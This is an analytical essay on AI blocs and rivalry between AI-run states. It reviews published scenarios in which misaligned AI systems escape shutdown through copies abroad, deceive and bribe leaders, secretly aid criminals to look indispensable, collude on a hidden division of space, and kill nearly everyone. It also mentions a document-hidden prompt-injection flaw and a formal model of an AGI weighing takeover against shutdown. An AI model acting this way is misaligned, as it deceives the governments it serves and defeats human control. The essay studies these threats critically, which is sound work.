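Countries have not sorted neatly into American and Chinese camps. The National listed Kazakhstan as a Pax Silica member in June, and the country became a founding member of WAICO in July. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and has built on Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE has no Chinese company among its FedAI partners, but it plans to let its ministries use open models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

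A state could use different suppliers for different jobs, perhaps renting an American model for cyber defence and running an open Chinese one for tax records. It would then belong to two blocs, and each supplier could stop only part of the government. But the systems would have to exchange data, and if the American supplier objected to sharing files with a Chinese model, the state might have to choose between them. The US government has already written a similar choice into its export packages, and it could go further by refusing chips to any government that ran Chinese models.

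Mixing suppliers helps only if the state can move work between them. Suppose a ministry has 500 AI agents, and moving and testing each one takes five days of staff time. Twenty engineers would need 125 working days, or about six months. If another supplier already handled half the work, the engineers could move the rest in about three months. A ministry that moved a few agents every year would find out whether its plan worked before it had to switch suppliers.

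Poor countries are the least able to afford such preparations. Segal doubts that sovereign AI is realistic even for middle powers, let alone developing countries, if building models keeps requiring enormous amounts of money and energy. He also warns that companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Poor countries may end up in the most tightly bound blocs, because they will have accepted a complete package from whoever offered to pay for it.

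### Rival governments on the same model

Political rivals in different diplomatic camps could also depend on the same AI system. India has signed the San Francisco declaration and Pakistan helped found WAICO, but both governments could rent the same American model or download the same Chinese one.

If two rival governments rented the same AI system, the supplier might see both sides' plans during a crisis. It could pass one side's plans to the other, or its own government could order it to. It could also cut off one side just before a battle, which could affect who won. A supplier that both sides trusted might help prevent a war, for instance by confirming that neither was preparing to attack. But two governments that trusted a company in a third country that much would probably have found another mediator already.

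If two rival governments used the same open-weight model, each could use its own copy to predict what the other's would advise. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but it could also create false confidence, because the rival's copy would have different instructions and secret information, and the rival might have retrained it. Even a government that had predicted the advice correctly in several small border disputes could be badly wrong in the next one.

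The two sides would also share weaknesses. Suppose India found a phrase that, hidden in a document, made the model reveal whatever file it was reading. If both countries rented the model, India could report the flaw, and the supplier would fix it for Pakistan too. If each ran its own copy, India could fix its own and keep the flaw secret, leaving Pakistan's vulnerable. Both would then have a strong reason to search for such flaws, and neither could be sure what the other had found.

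If such a system came to rule both countries, it would be unclear whether the world had one AI ruler or two. Each copy would be instructed to serve a different state, which would make them rivals in Wu's sense as long as those instructions determined their goals. If their shared training mattered more, the copies might have the same goals and reason to work together, in which case one system would effectively govern both states, though they would remain formally separate.

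## What do the worked-out scenarios of rival AI powers describe?

In one published scenario, India and Pakistan end up running the same AI system, and it serves neither country. Several groups have written stories like this, which follow governments, companies and AI systems over months or years. Such a story can show how each event could follow from the one before, but not that the whole chain is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Extra detail lowers that chance further, though it usually makes the story more convincing.

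In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop on AI futures for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the industry. In their report on it, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to suppose that each future has happened and consider what would follow, rather than judge how likely it is. They argue that governments should plan for human-level AI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years is only 5%.

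### An AI system that offers itself to governments

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes place mostly in 2027 and 2028. OpenBrain, an American company, leads two domestic competitors by a month. The Chinese company DeepCent trails by more than six months but catches up by stealing OpenBrain's models. The three AI systems that come to matter are OpenBrain's Agent-4 and DeepCent's Deep-2, which are misaligned, and Elara-3, from the American company Elaris Labs, which is aligned.

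In October 2027 American officials judge that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down, then forces the company to sell most of its computing power to Elaris. But copies of Agent-4 survive abroad, and in November it writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they needn't trust it completely but should trust the Americans even less. It says any government can run it in its own data centres, watch what it does and switch it off. It also mentions what it could do personally for leaders who might be tempted.

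The United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that hosts Agent-4 and to restrict trade with its country. It also sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that want to use Elara-3. In return, they must let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4, and the United States will open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Israel, get votes on a few major decisions, such as any step that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

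This is a generous offer. Based on figures from May 2025, 15% of American AI computing power was about 11% of the world total, not far below China's total. But if 50 countries split it equally, each would get only about 0.2% of the world total. The United States also doesn't promise access to later models.

More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the American offer because they see it as continued dependence. They think they can control Agent-4. They make the usual argument for hosting a model at home, and they are right that no supplier can cut them off. The danger is that every copy of Agent-4 has the same goals, so governments that think they have stayed out of a bloc have joined one led by the system they are hosting.

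Governments start by giving Agent-4 minor tasks. It secretly helps criminal groups and then helps governments fight them, which makes it look indispensable. As fear of war grows, many governments let it control drone and missile targeting. Deep-2 gains similar influence in China, although neither system gets into any country's nuclear command.

On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a leading project to provoke similar sabotage, but in the scenario two AI systems have been inciting the saboteurs. On Elara-3's advice, the United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

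Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they now offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. Other governments hear only about an AI arms control treaty, which the United States, China and a handful of other countries sign by the end of the year.

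The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough suitable chips will take nearly a year. For the first few months, the signatories switch off about 90% of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden computing below 5% of the total. Even if they succeed, the hidden chips could amount to half as much computing power as the legal ones, and they would still have their fast connections. Auditors then get tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training AI, so the signatories can restore the connections and gradually reopen data centres. In the story, the treaty could collapse at any time.

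It holds, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and countries join a US-led world government. The contest among several AI systems ends with one enforcer that nobody can defy, which Bostrom would probably call a singleton.

### What the plot needs

The AI Futures Project story depends on several companies being nearly level. If OpenBrain had been far ahead, the United States would have had no good substitute for Agent-4. The gaps the story assumes between companies are close to the real ones in 2026. But a close race helps only if one of the competitors gets alignment right. If each of three companies independently had a 50% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. With a 10% chance each, that falls to 27%. The story's author says Elaris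 succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team.

Fast progress matters even more. Only about three months pass between Agent-4's first appearance and the treaty. Host governments accept a system they distrust because they expect the United States to leave them behind within a year. Agent-4 and Deep-2 settle because Elara-3 will soon surpass them. With ten years to decide, the same governments could test Agent-4 on small jobs, train their own engineers or build something else together. The author thinks much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, as long as AI still improved this quickly.

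The AI systems must also be able to trust one another's promises. At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither could win alone. That reason wouldn't hold Elara-3 to a bargain once it became much stronger, so the story needs Consensus-1. But the three systems then have to give Consensus-1 the right goals, which is the same problem OpenBrain failed to solve with Agent-4. They are only fairly sure they have succeeded.

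The weaker side gets three-quarters of space, which looks odd at first. Suppose the American side had a 90% chance of winning a war and keeping all of space. It would prefer a guaranteed quarter only if it thought the war itself would be at least as bad as losing another 65% of space. That could be reasonable, since billions of people could die and a quarter of the universe is already more than anyone can imagine using. A government that cared less about casualties, or doubted that the threat was real, would fight or call the bluff.

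Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Those exercises are weak evidence, since the players may share the organisers' assumptions. The scenario's author says it is hard to tell whether the deal would hold, and that he wrote it as holding largely because that was easier to model.

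### The author's lessons and his readers' doubts

According to the AI Futures Project story, a close race has three main effects. Companies spend less on safety because they fear falling behind. They also release powerful systems sooner to raise money, which alerts the public. In the story, an AI system's change to hospital software kills four patients, and the outcry prepares the government to act against Agent-4 later. Finally, more companies produce a wider variety of AI systems, both aligned and misaligned, and the story leaves open whether this helps.

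He gives each kind of system two advantages. Aligned systems are telling the truth when they say they are trustworthy, and people who recognise this will support them. Misaligned systems can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, and they don't need to ask permission or obey the law. In the story, Elara-3 eventually wins because of American computing power, but he thinks the other two would have won with more time.

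His remark about advice may matter most for AI blocs. Governments that consult Elara-3 make better decisions over time, while those that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 make worse ones, because those two give advice that serves their own interests. A government that chose either of them would therefore become less able to see its mistake.

One reader of the AI Futures Project story objected that the public and the American government would barely react until it was too late, and the author replied that he considers this quite possible. Another said the story neglects the fight over chips, because a losing country might destroy the factories that make them. The author answered that cyberattacks would damage chips with less backlash than bombs, and that in an earlier draft these attacks slowed AI progress by about 10%. He agreed that an attack on Taiwan was plausible and had considered writing a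 separate scenario about it. Leaving Taiwan out is a serious gap, because the treaty depends on a year of uninterrupted chip production.

A third reader asked why Agent-4 and Deep-2 would reveal their weapons to Elara-3, and why other countries would sign a treaty they had reason to suspect. The author replies to the first question that the two systems would attack at once without a deal, so they would lose little by giving a warning. This is convincing, but his answer to the second question is less so. He says that the other countries would have few alternatives and that three AI systems with superhuman powers of persuasion would be urging them to sign, but persuasion that powerful could be used to explain almost any gap in a plot.

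Another commenter doubted that people would still be in charge at the end, even in Washington. As Consensus-1 took on more work, the human committee could only approve decisions it had no time to examine. The author meant the ending to be a partial victory for humanity, but it may well amount to AI rule, since no government could defy or remove Consensus-1.

### The same treaty in *AI 2027*

The idea of Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In that story OpenBrain has no close American rival, and the ending depends on what happens after its researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

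In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. That successor and its Chinese counterpart, also misaligned, design Consensus-1 together. Both governments believe Consensus-1 will keep the peace between them, but it serves the two AI systems. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system it can control. The Chinese system, still misaligned, betrays its government in return for a share of distant space.

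In both endings, the United States and China announce a treaty, and most people are relieved. Someone reading only the public text could not tell which ending would follow. The endings differ in whether the American system is aligned when it starts to negotiate. The Chinese government does not get what it agreed to in either one.

The later story's author was surprised that it ended so much like the slowdown. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another where it protected the interests of many countries, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. It is weak evidence because he worked with the same team and borrowed its central device.

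### Blocs run by governments and companies

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives people a larger role. It contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Most of the scenarios have two fully told endings. "Multipolar World" comes closest to describing a lasting rivalry between blocs. In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. Chinese ships then surround Taiwan. After nuclear threats, each side agrees to suspend some military AI programmes, although neither can check that the other has done so.

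The European Union and several neutral countries place auditors in data centres and chip factories. The EU then argues that it can't inspect what it doesn't understand, so it needs its own advanced AI. The United States and China agree on condition that they jointly oversee Europe's AI supply chains, and three blocs emerge. Peace lasts because neither superpower will start a war over intelligence it can't confirm. But auditors can't tell ordinary commercial use from secret training, so governments severely restrict commercial AI and markets crash.

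A single decision separates this ending from the other, "Hot War", in which China lands troops on Taiwan instead of only blockading it. The state of AI in 2028 makes neither ending inevitable.

In "Decentralised Mayhem", power is spread much more widely. A research group removes the safeguards from a strong open-weight model, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China respond with matching bans on publishing large models. In "A Bright Winter", AI stops improving much and becomes an ordinary tool. Both endings start from a plateau in AI progress in 2026 that hasn't happened. Neither contains rival AI rulers, since sharing technology widely doesn't by itself create several centres of power.

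In "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to tighten its data rules, the companies threaten to reduce their service or leave, and the EU backs down. They then use the same threat against American states, none of which wants to lose the service alone. Elections continue, but legislators write laws that won't provoke the companies. People run the companies, so this isn't AI rule, but the scenario shows how governments could lose real authority without any misaligned system.

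Cass-Beggs and da Mota also treat companies and states separately, in two versions of their "Hypercompetition" scenario. In the first, five companies have superintelligence: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. A few people run each company, and governments either leave the companies alone or take orders from them. In the second, the American and Chinese governments each control one superintelligence. Neither can safely attack the other, and peace might last if both systems accurately advised their governments that peace was in their interest. Both versions assume that people can control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call this highly unrealistic on a short timescale, but include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

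Cass-Beggs and da Mota also disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether controllable and uncontrollable superintelligences could coexist for long. They assume one kind would disempower the other. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3 and its two rivals do coexist, but only because Consensus-1 enforces their bargain. If nobody can build a trustworthy enforcer, CIGI's assumption seems more plausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't think the number of competing systems matters much if all of them are uncontrollable, because a fight between them is unlikely to return power to people.

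| Scenario | Who rules | How many powers | What keeps the peace | What happens to people | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way division of space | Consensus-1, above a US-led world government | Three rival AI systems, then one enforcer | The bargain built into Consensus-1 | They prosper but lose three-quarters of space | An aligned Elara-3 and a reliable Consensus-1 |
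| *AI 2027*, slowdown | American leaders with an aligned AI | Two, then one | A treaty and new chips | They survive and prosper | Shutting Agent-4 down in time |
| *AI 2027*, race | Consensus-1 | Two, then one | A bargain between misaligned systems | Nearly all die | Keeping Agent-4 in use |
| Multipolar World | Human governments | Three blocs | Auditors and fear of nuclear war | They live under threat, with little commercial AI | Tamper-proof chips arriving before a war |
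| Silicon Blackmail | Companies, through elected governments | Three companies | Governments avoid provoking the companies | They keep their freedoms, but their votes count for less | Governments having no other supplier |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Human governments | Many | Better cyber defences | They face more crime and trust less | Safeguards on open models |
| Hypercompetition, companies | The heads of five companies | Five | No company can be sure of beating the rest | They are at the mercy of a few executives | The character of those executives |
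| Hypercompetition, states | The American and Chinese governments | Two | Fear of retaliation, perhaps good AI advice | They could become rich or die in a war | Avoiding miscalculation |

### What the scenarios share and leave out

In both AI Futures Project stories, rivalry between AI rulers is brief and ends with a single power. The longer rivalries in these scenarios are between governments or companies that still control their AI. None of the scenarios describes a world in which several AI-ruled states coexist for decades, as human states do. This may be because such a world would be unstable, or only because it is hard to write about.

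The treaties also depend on new chips. In "Multipolar World", these are at least two years away, and until they arrive governments have to give up much of the commercial value of AI. The AI Futures Project allows nearly a year to make enough chips, with the harshest restrictions in the first few months. Neither story gives much detail on how governments would keep public support in the meantime.

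In 2028, a US presidential election year, Agent-4's rivals and hosts switch off most of the world's AI computing. The story describes an economy in disarray and people who fear complete collapse, but no election. A candidate could promise to leave the treaty, and a new administration would discover that its predecessor had secretly given away three-quarters of the universe. Özcan and colleagues describe a newly inaugurated American president in July 2031, when no inauguration is due. They also describe protests, layoffs and angry parliaments, but mostly as background to decisions by presidents and chief executives.

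Small states have almost no part. The countries named as refusing the American offer are all large, and most small ones could not run Agent-4 at home. Only countries with enough computing power to break the treaty need to sign it. A country like Albania could accept American inspectors in November and learn in December that other countries had decided its future. Even India, with 1.4 billion people, disappears from the story after agreeing to host Agent-4, and there is no explanation of how it comes to join a world government led by the country it defied.

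The largest omission from these scenarios is slow progress that ends in AI rule. The Centre for Future Generations describes a plateau, but no AI system gains power in it. In CIGI's "Precarious Precipice", AI improves steadily without matching people at everything, and people gradually lose their place in decisions, but the scenario stops before AI rules any state. A finance ministry could lose its last experts over twenty years and come to depend on an AI supplier, while a neighbour's ministry does the same with a different supplier. That would take no escaped AI, superintelligence or war. None of these groups has written such a scenario, perhaps because it makes a duller story.

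## Would AI-run states fight each other more or less than human-run ones?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rulers who knew how a war would end could do better by agreeing to that result in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines why rational governments that take all the losses into account could still fail to agree and end up fighting. He sets aside wars that irrational leaders start and wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Because rational governments can also go to war, replacing hot-headed leaders with calculating ones would remove only some of the causes of war.

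### A deal that beats war

Suppose that two AI-ruled states, A and B, both claim a strait whose tolls are worth 1. A would win a war for it with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, war is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both do better with any split that gives A a share between

p − a and p + b

If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than war. At 0.6, for example, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

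This range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, whatever the odds of winning. If A had a 90% chance of winning, it would demand more, but there would be just as much room for a deal. This counts against the idea that a balance of power keeps the peace by itself. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that near-parity in AI between the United States and China is good, because the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no rival had them. In Fearon's model, nuclear weapons prevent war by raising its cost, which widens the range. Evenly matched AI systems would have the same effect only if a war between them would be ruinous.

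AI may instead reduce the losses each side expects from war. African Futures and Innovation also reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian officials announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. An attacker that risks only machines has less reason to hold back. If each side's expected losses fell from 0.1 to 0.02, A's share would have to lie between 0.58 and 0.62 for both sides to prefer a deal to war, and a small misjudgement could rule one out. An AI ruler with copies of itself in friendly countries might also not fear for its survival, whereas a human dictator who loses a war may lose his life. But the power stations and data centres that an AI ruler runs on would be obvious targets.

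Fearon weighs the losses from a war against the value of what the two sides are fighting over. Losses that would make a war over a strait absurd might seem acceptable in a war over which system will run the world.

### Disagreement about who would win

Fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the tolls. If A gives itself a 60% chance of winning and B gives itself 70%, A will insist on at least 0.5 of the tolls and B on at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the total. A deal is possible only while the two estimates add up to less than 120%.

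Two rational governments with the same information should agree on how a war between them would go. Fearon concludes that if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, perhaps about its weapons, its plans or its willingness to fight. They can't simply tell each other, because each could get better terms by exaggerating its strength. A government that explained how it planned to win might also ruin the plan.

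AI systems might be able to prove claims that human governments cannot. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. He suggests that rivals could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what a deal requires. If proof is easy, even reluctant states may have to offer it. The strongest state gains by proving its strength, so the next strongest must do the same to avoid looking weaker than it is, and so on.

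AI rulers might also learn more from a crisis. An opponent who refuses to back down may be stronger than expected, yet Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had lowered their estimate of their chances of winning for that reason. A system that adjusted its estimate after every message would avoid some wars of the kind human pride has caused. It might also avoid wars that states fight to look tough to others, if it could prove its resolve some other way.

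However, some kinds of strength disappear once a state proves it has them. If A knows of a flaw in B's air-defence software, for example, it can't prove this without showing B what to repair. Katzke and Futerman note that inspections can also reveal military secrets, and in an AI-ruled state the system an inspector wants to question might also run the army.

The AI rulers might not know who would win. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. He writes about wars between AI and people, and some of his reasons apply less when AI systems face each other. For instance, he expects people and AI to analyse data differently, but two AI systems might well analyse it alike. Even so, a war between AI systems would still have no precedent, and they can behave unpredictably in conditions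 unlike those of their training.

Better information can also hurt one side. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a defender does worse when an AI system learns the facts, partly because the system can't credibly promise to withhold them. To see how this could happen, suppose that half of all states are weak, and that an attacker gains 1 by attacking a weak state and loses 2 by attacking a strong one. If it can't tell them apart, it loses 0.5 on average by attacking, so it attacks no one. Once strong states can prove their strength, the attacker can infer that states offering no proof are weak. A weak state could still avoid an attack by making concessions, but it didn't need to make any before.

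If A and B used closely related models, the models might share the same errors, and whether this led to war would depend on the error. Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 60% but both models estimated it at 90%. The two states would agree on a split that heavily favored A, and they would not fight. But if each model overrated the state it served by 15 percentage points, A would expect to win 75% of the time and B 55%. A would demand at least 0.65 and B at least 0.45, and no split could satisfy both.

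### Shifting power

Two states can agree exactly on each side's odds of winning a war and still fight. Suppose the strait earns 1 a year in tolls for ten years. B has a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance from next year, because A's AI is about to improve. War costs each side 0.1 whenever it happens, and the winner keeps all the tolls from then on.

| What B could do | Calculation | Worth to B |
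|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Accept peace without guarantees | At most 1 + (0.1 × 9 − 0.1) | 1.8 |
| Accept a binding promise of 0.4 a year | 0.4 × 10 | 4.0 |

Without guarantees, the most A can do is give B all of this year's tolls. From next year, B would probably lose a war, so it would have to accept any offer slightly better than the 0.8 that war would be worth to it over the remaining nine years. B therefore fights now. This is worse for A too, because war is worth 5.9 to A, while a binding promise to pay B 0.4 a year would have been worth 6.0. A would be willing to make that promise, but B knows that A could cut the payments next year and that B could do little about it.

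In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon stresses that the state need not expect its rival to attack, and such a war requires neither hatred nor misunderstanding. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

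The danger comes from sudden shifts in power. B would keep the peace if its chance of winning stayed above a third. It would also do so if that chance fell to 10% in nine equal yearly steps, because A could use each year's tolls to compensate B for that year's decline. AI may not improve so evenly. Goldstein lists three reasons to expect large shifts: developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Faster negotiation wouldn't solve the problem, because the limit is how much A can hand over before the shift.

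*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that human policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could make preventive war less likely. An AI ruler, being an advanced AI itself, would be very unlikely to dismiss it, so AI-run states may lack this restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, however, argues that even between human-run states, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

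*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that it would be very hard for the United States to credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if they were confident that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and use it. If they were unsure, a little reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. AI-ruled rivals that forecast each other's progress accurately would therefore find it harder to reassure each other, unless they were also much better at making credible promises.

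AI systems might be able to make reliable promises to each other. Clifton suggests that two systems could build a successor to carry out their treaty, much like Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project story. If such promises were reliable, B could accept 0.4 a year and the preventive war would not happen. Human states have never had a good substitute for trust, so this would be AI rule's greatest advantage in keeping the peace.

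Whether AI-ruled states fight more or less than human ones may depend on which abilities AIs gain first. Clifton warns that early AGIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Even an AI ruler that knew how to make itself more transparent might delay doing so if the work would make it fall behind its rivals. AI-ruled states could therefore be more warlike than human ones at first and more peaceful later, if they survived the early years.

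A rising state that can't make a binding promise could still limit its own strength. In the strait example, A could give B enough chips to keep B's chance of winning above a third. Similarly, under the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let rivals make compensating gains. But a concession that makes the other side stronger also lets it demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more concessions, and the two countries went to war. Chips pose the same problem because the recipient can use them to win the next dispute.

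### The temptation to strike first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would happily shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise not to.

Suppose that A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does, which leaves B a 55% chance when it attacks first. If each side loses 0.1 of the strait's value by fighting, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the strait can give both sides as much as they would expect from a surprise attack. A split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would be better for both than a war in which they attacked at the same time, but each would always be tempted to break it by attacking first.

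Cyberattacks could create this temptation to strike first, because an attacker may get only one chance to use a flaw before the victim fixes it. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thinks they mainly make other disputes harder to settle. The European powers that went to war in the summer of 1914 had previously been at peace with the same weapons. If AI-ruled states' weapons changed every few months, last year's peace would be little evidence that they could stay at peace with this year's weapons.

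### Prizes nobody can divide, and rulers who want everything

Some prizes seem impossible to split. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over who would take the Spanish throne, which two princes couldn't share. AI rulers might face the same problem over which system will be the world's only superintelligence.

Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the disputed thing can't be divided. Princes once bought and sold land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France. Rivals could also take turns holding a territory or draw lots for it. Domestic politics, particularly nationalism, often prevents such deals. An AI ruler that didn't need its citizens' support could trade away a province as easily as an eighteenth-century prince could. That would make peace easier, but it might be dreadful for the people living there.

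Two states could toss a coin for a prize they can't divide, such as a holy site, but this works only if the loser accepts the result. The loser would still have an army and no reason to accept, which is why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. AI rulers that could bind themselves to the result would have little reason to fight over such prizes.

Whether rulers fight may depend more on how they value partial shares than on what they are fighting over. The calculations so far assume that half a strait is worth half as much as the whole. If each ruler instead valued a share at its square root, with the same odds and costs, half the strait would be worth about 71% as much as the whole. A would then accept as little as 0.25 and B as little as 0.09, so a wide range of splits would keep the peace. If each ruler valued a share at its square, half would be worth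 only a quarter as much as the whole. A would insist on about 0.71 and B on about 0.55, which add up to more than the whole strait, so no split would keep the peace, although a binding lottery for the whole strait still would.

Fearon assumes that leaders usually dislike gambling with their countries, with Hitler as a possible exception. We can't assume the same of AI systems, because their attitude to risk depends on how developers train them. Some might be easy to satisfy, and two rival systems might want such different things that both could have nearly all they wanted, but others might want everything.

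Some AI rulers might even want their rivals to suffer. If each ruler disliked its rival's gains half as much as it liked its own, the acceptable range in the original example would shrink from 0.2 to less than 0.07. If it disliked them just as much, the range would vanish. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely but explains how milder forms could arise. Training that rewards a system for beating others, rather than for doing well, teaches it to accept losses when its opponents lose more. An army could accidentally produce this kind of ruler by scoring its AI in war games on the margin of victory.

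### Racing to commit first

A ruler that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides a dispute between two AI systems into two stages. In the first, each system decides what limits to place on its own later behaviour, such as making itself unable to accept less than half. In the second, they exchange demands and say what they will do if talks fail. If one system has committed to accepting no less than 50% and the other no less than 70%, they can't agree, even if both would prefer a compromise.

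Suppose two rulers are contesting a prize worth 1, war is worth 0.3 to each, and two flexible rulers would split the prize evenly. A ruler that commits to taking 0.65 leaves a flexible rival with 0.35, which the rival accepts because it is better than war. If both commit to 0.65, they fight. Each ruler expects to do better by committing unless it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to commit too. Two rulers who both put that chance at 50% will therefore commit and go to war, even though each chose sensibly given its beliefs.

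Human leaders often find a way to back down from a threat, such as having a minister resign or saying that an ultimatum was misunderstood. An AI system that had rewritten its own goals to make a threat believable might be unable to back down. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a system could also block incoming information so that its rival has nothing to gain by committing first. If both systems do this, neither learns of the other's commitment in time to respond.

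Conditional commitments could make these races safer. A ruler might demand 0.65 but agree to a coin toss if its rival has made an incompatible demand. A reader of the same essay proposed graded punishments instead. For example, two sides that each insist on 51% would damage each other's shares until both have 47%, wasting 6% of the prize but avoiding a wider war. Both schemes work only if the rulers think of them before locking themselves in. Clifton adds that rulers who become modestly better at committing could make matters worse, because they may be encouraged to issue more threats and carry them out more often.

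### Accidents and escalation at machine speed

Fast AI systems could also start a war by accident. Suppose that a false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up. A government that needs an hour to order a counterattack will discover the mistake in time, but a system that responds within a second won't. Its designers could make it wait ten minutes, but that would be dangerous if a real attack could destroy its forces in five. The safest protection is therefore a force that can survive a first strike, because its ruler can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

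The risk of war also depends on the number of confrontations. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's theory, argues that his causes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. AI systems might test each other's defences thousands of times a year. If each of 1,000 confrontations had a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in war, the yearly risk would be almost 10%.

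Secret attacks would weaken deterrence, since a state can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves cyberattacks more than defences, such attacks could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. It also describes simulations in which AI agents running eight countries quickly entered arms races, though no real cities were at risk.

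Two sides at war need to know where to stop. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Goldstein fears that AI and humanity would lack boundaries that both understand in the same way. AI-ruled states would still have coasts and cities, so they could keep many of the old limits, but computer networks lack such obvious boundaries.

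Speed could also help end a war. Early battles reveal which side is stronger, which removes one reason for fighting. A human government may still fight on for years because it can't admit that its soldiers died for nothing. An AI ruler without that pride could accept the new odds and order all its forces to stop at once.

### What a formal proof covers

The main model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has one AGI and one human authority, so it doesn't prove that AI rulers would fight each other. In an example, the AGI receives a payoff of 1 in each period, values each period 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period that people will shut it down permanently. Cooperation is worth about 50 to the AGI. Seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AGI loses in the takeover, so it does better by taking over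 if that loss is below about 49.

Saklakov then argues that no stable peace is possible between an AGI and the authority if the AGI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because the authority would foresee the attempt and try to shut the AGI down first. He also conjectures that if there are several AGIs, even one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the whole system and draw the others into conflict. His intuition is that the first to fight would force everyone else to react, but he offers no proof and leaves the analysis to future work.

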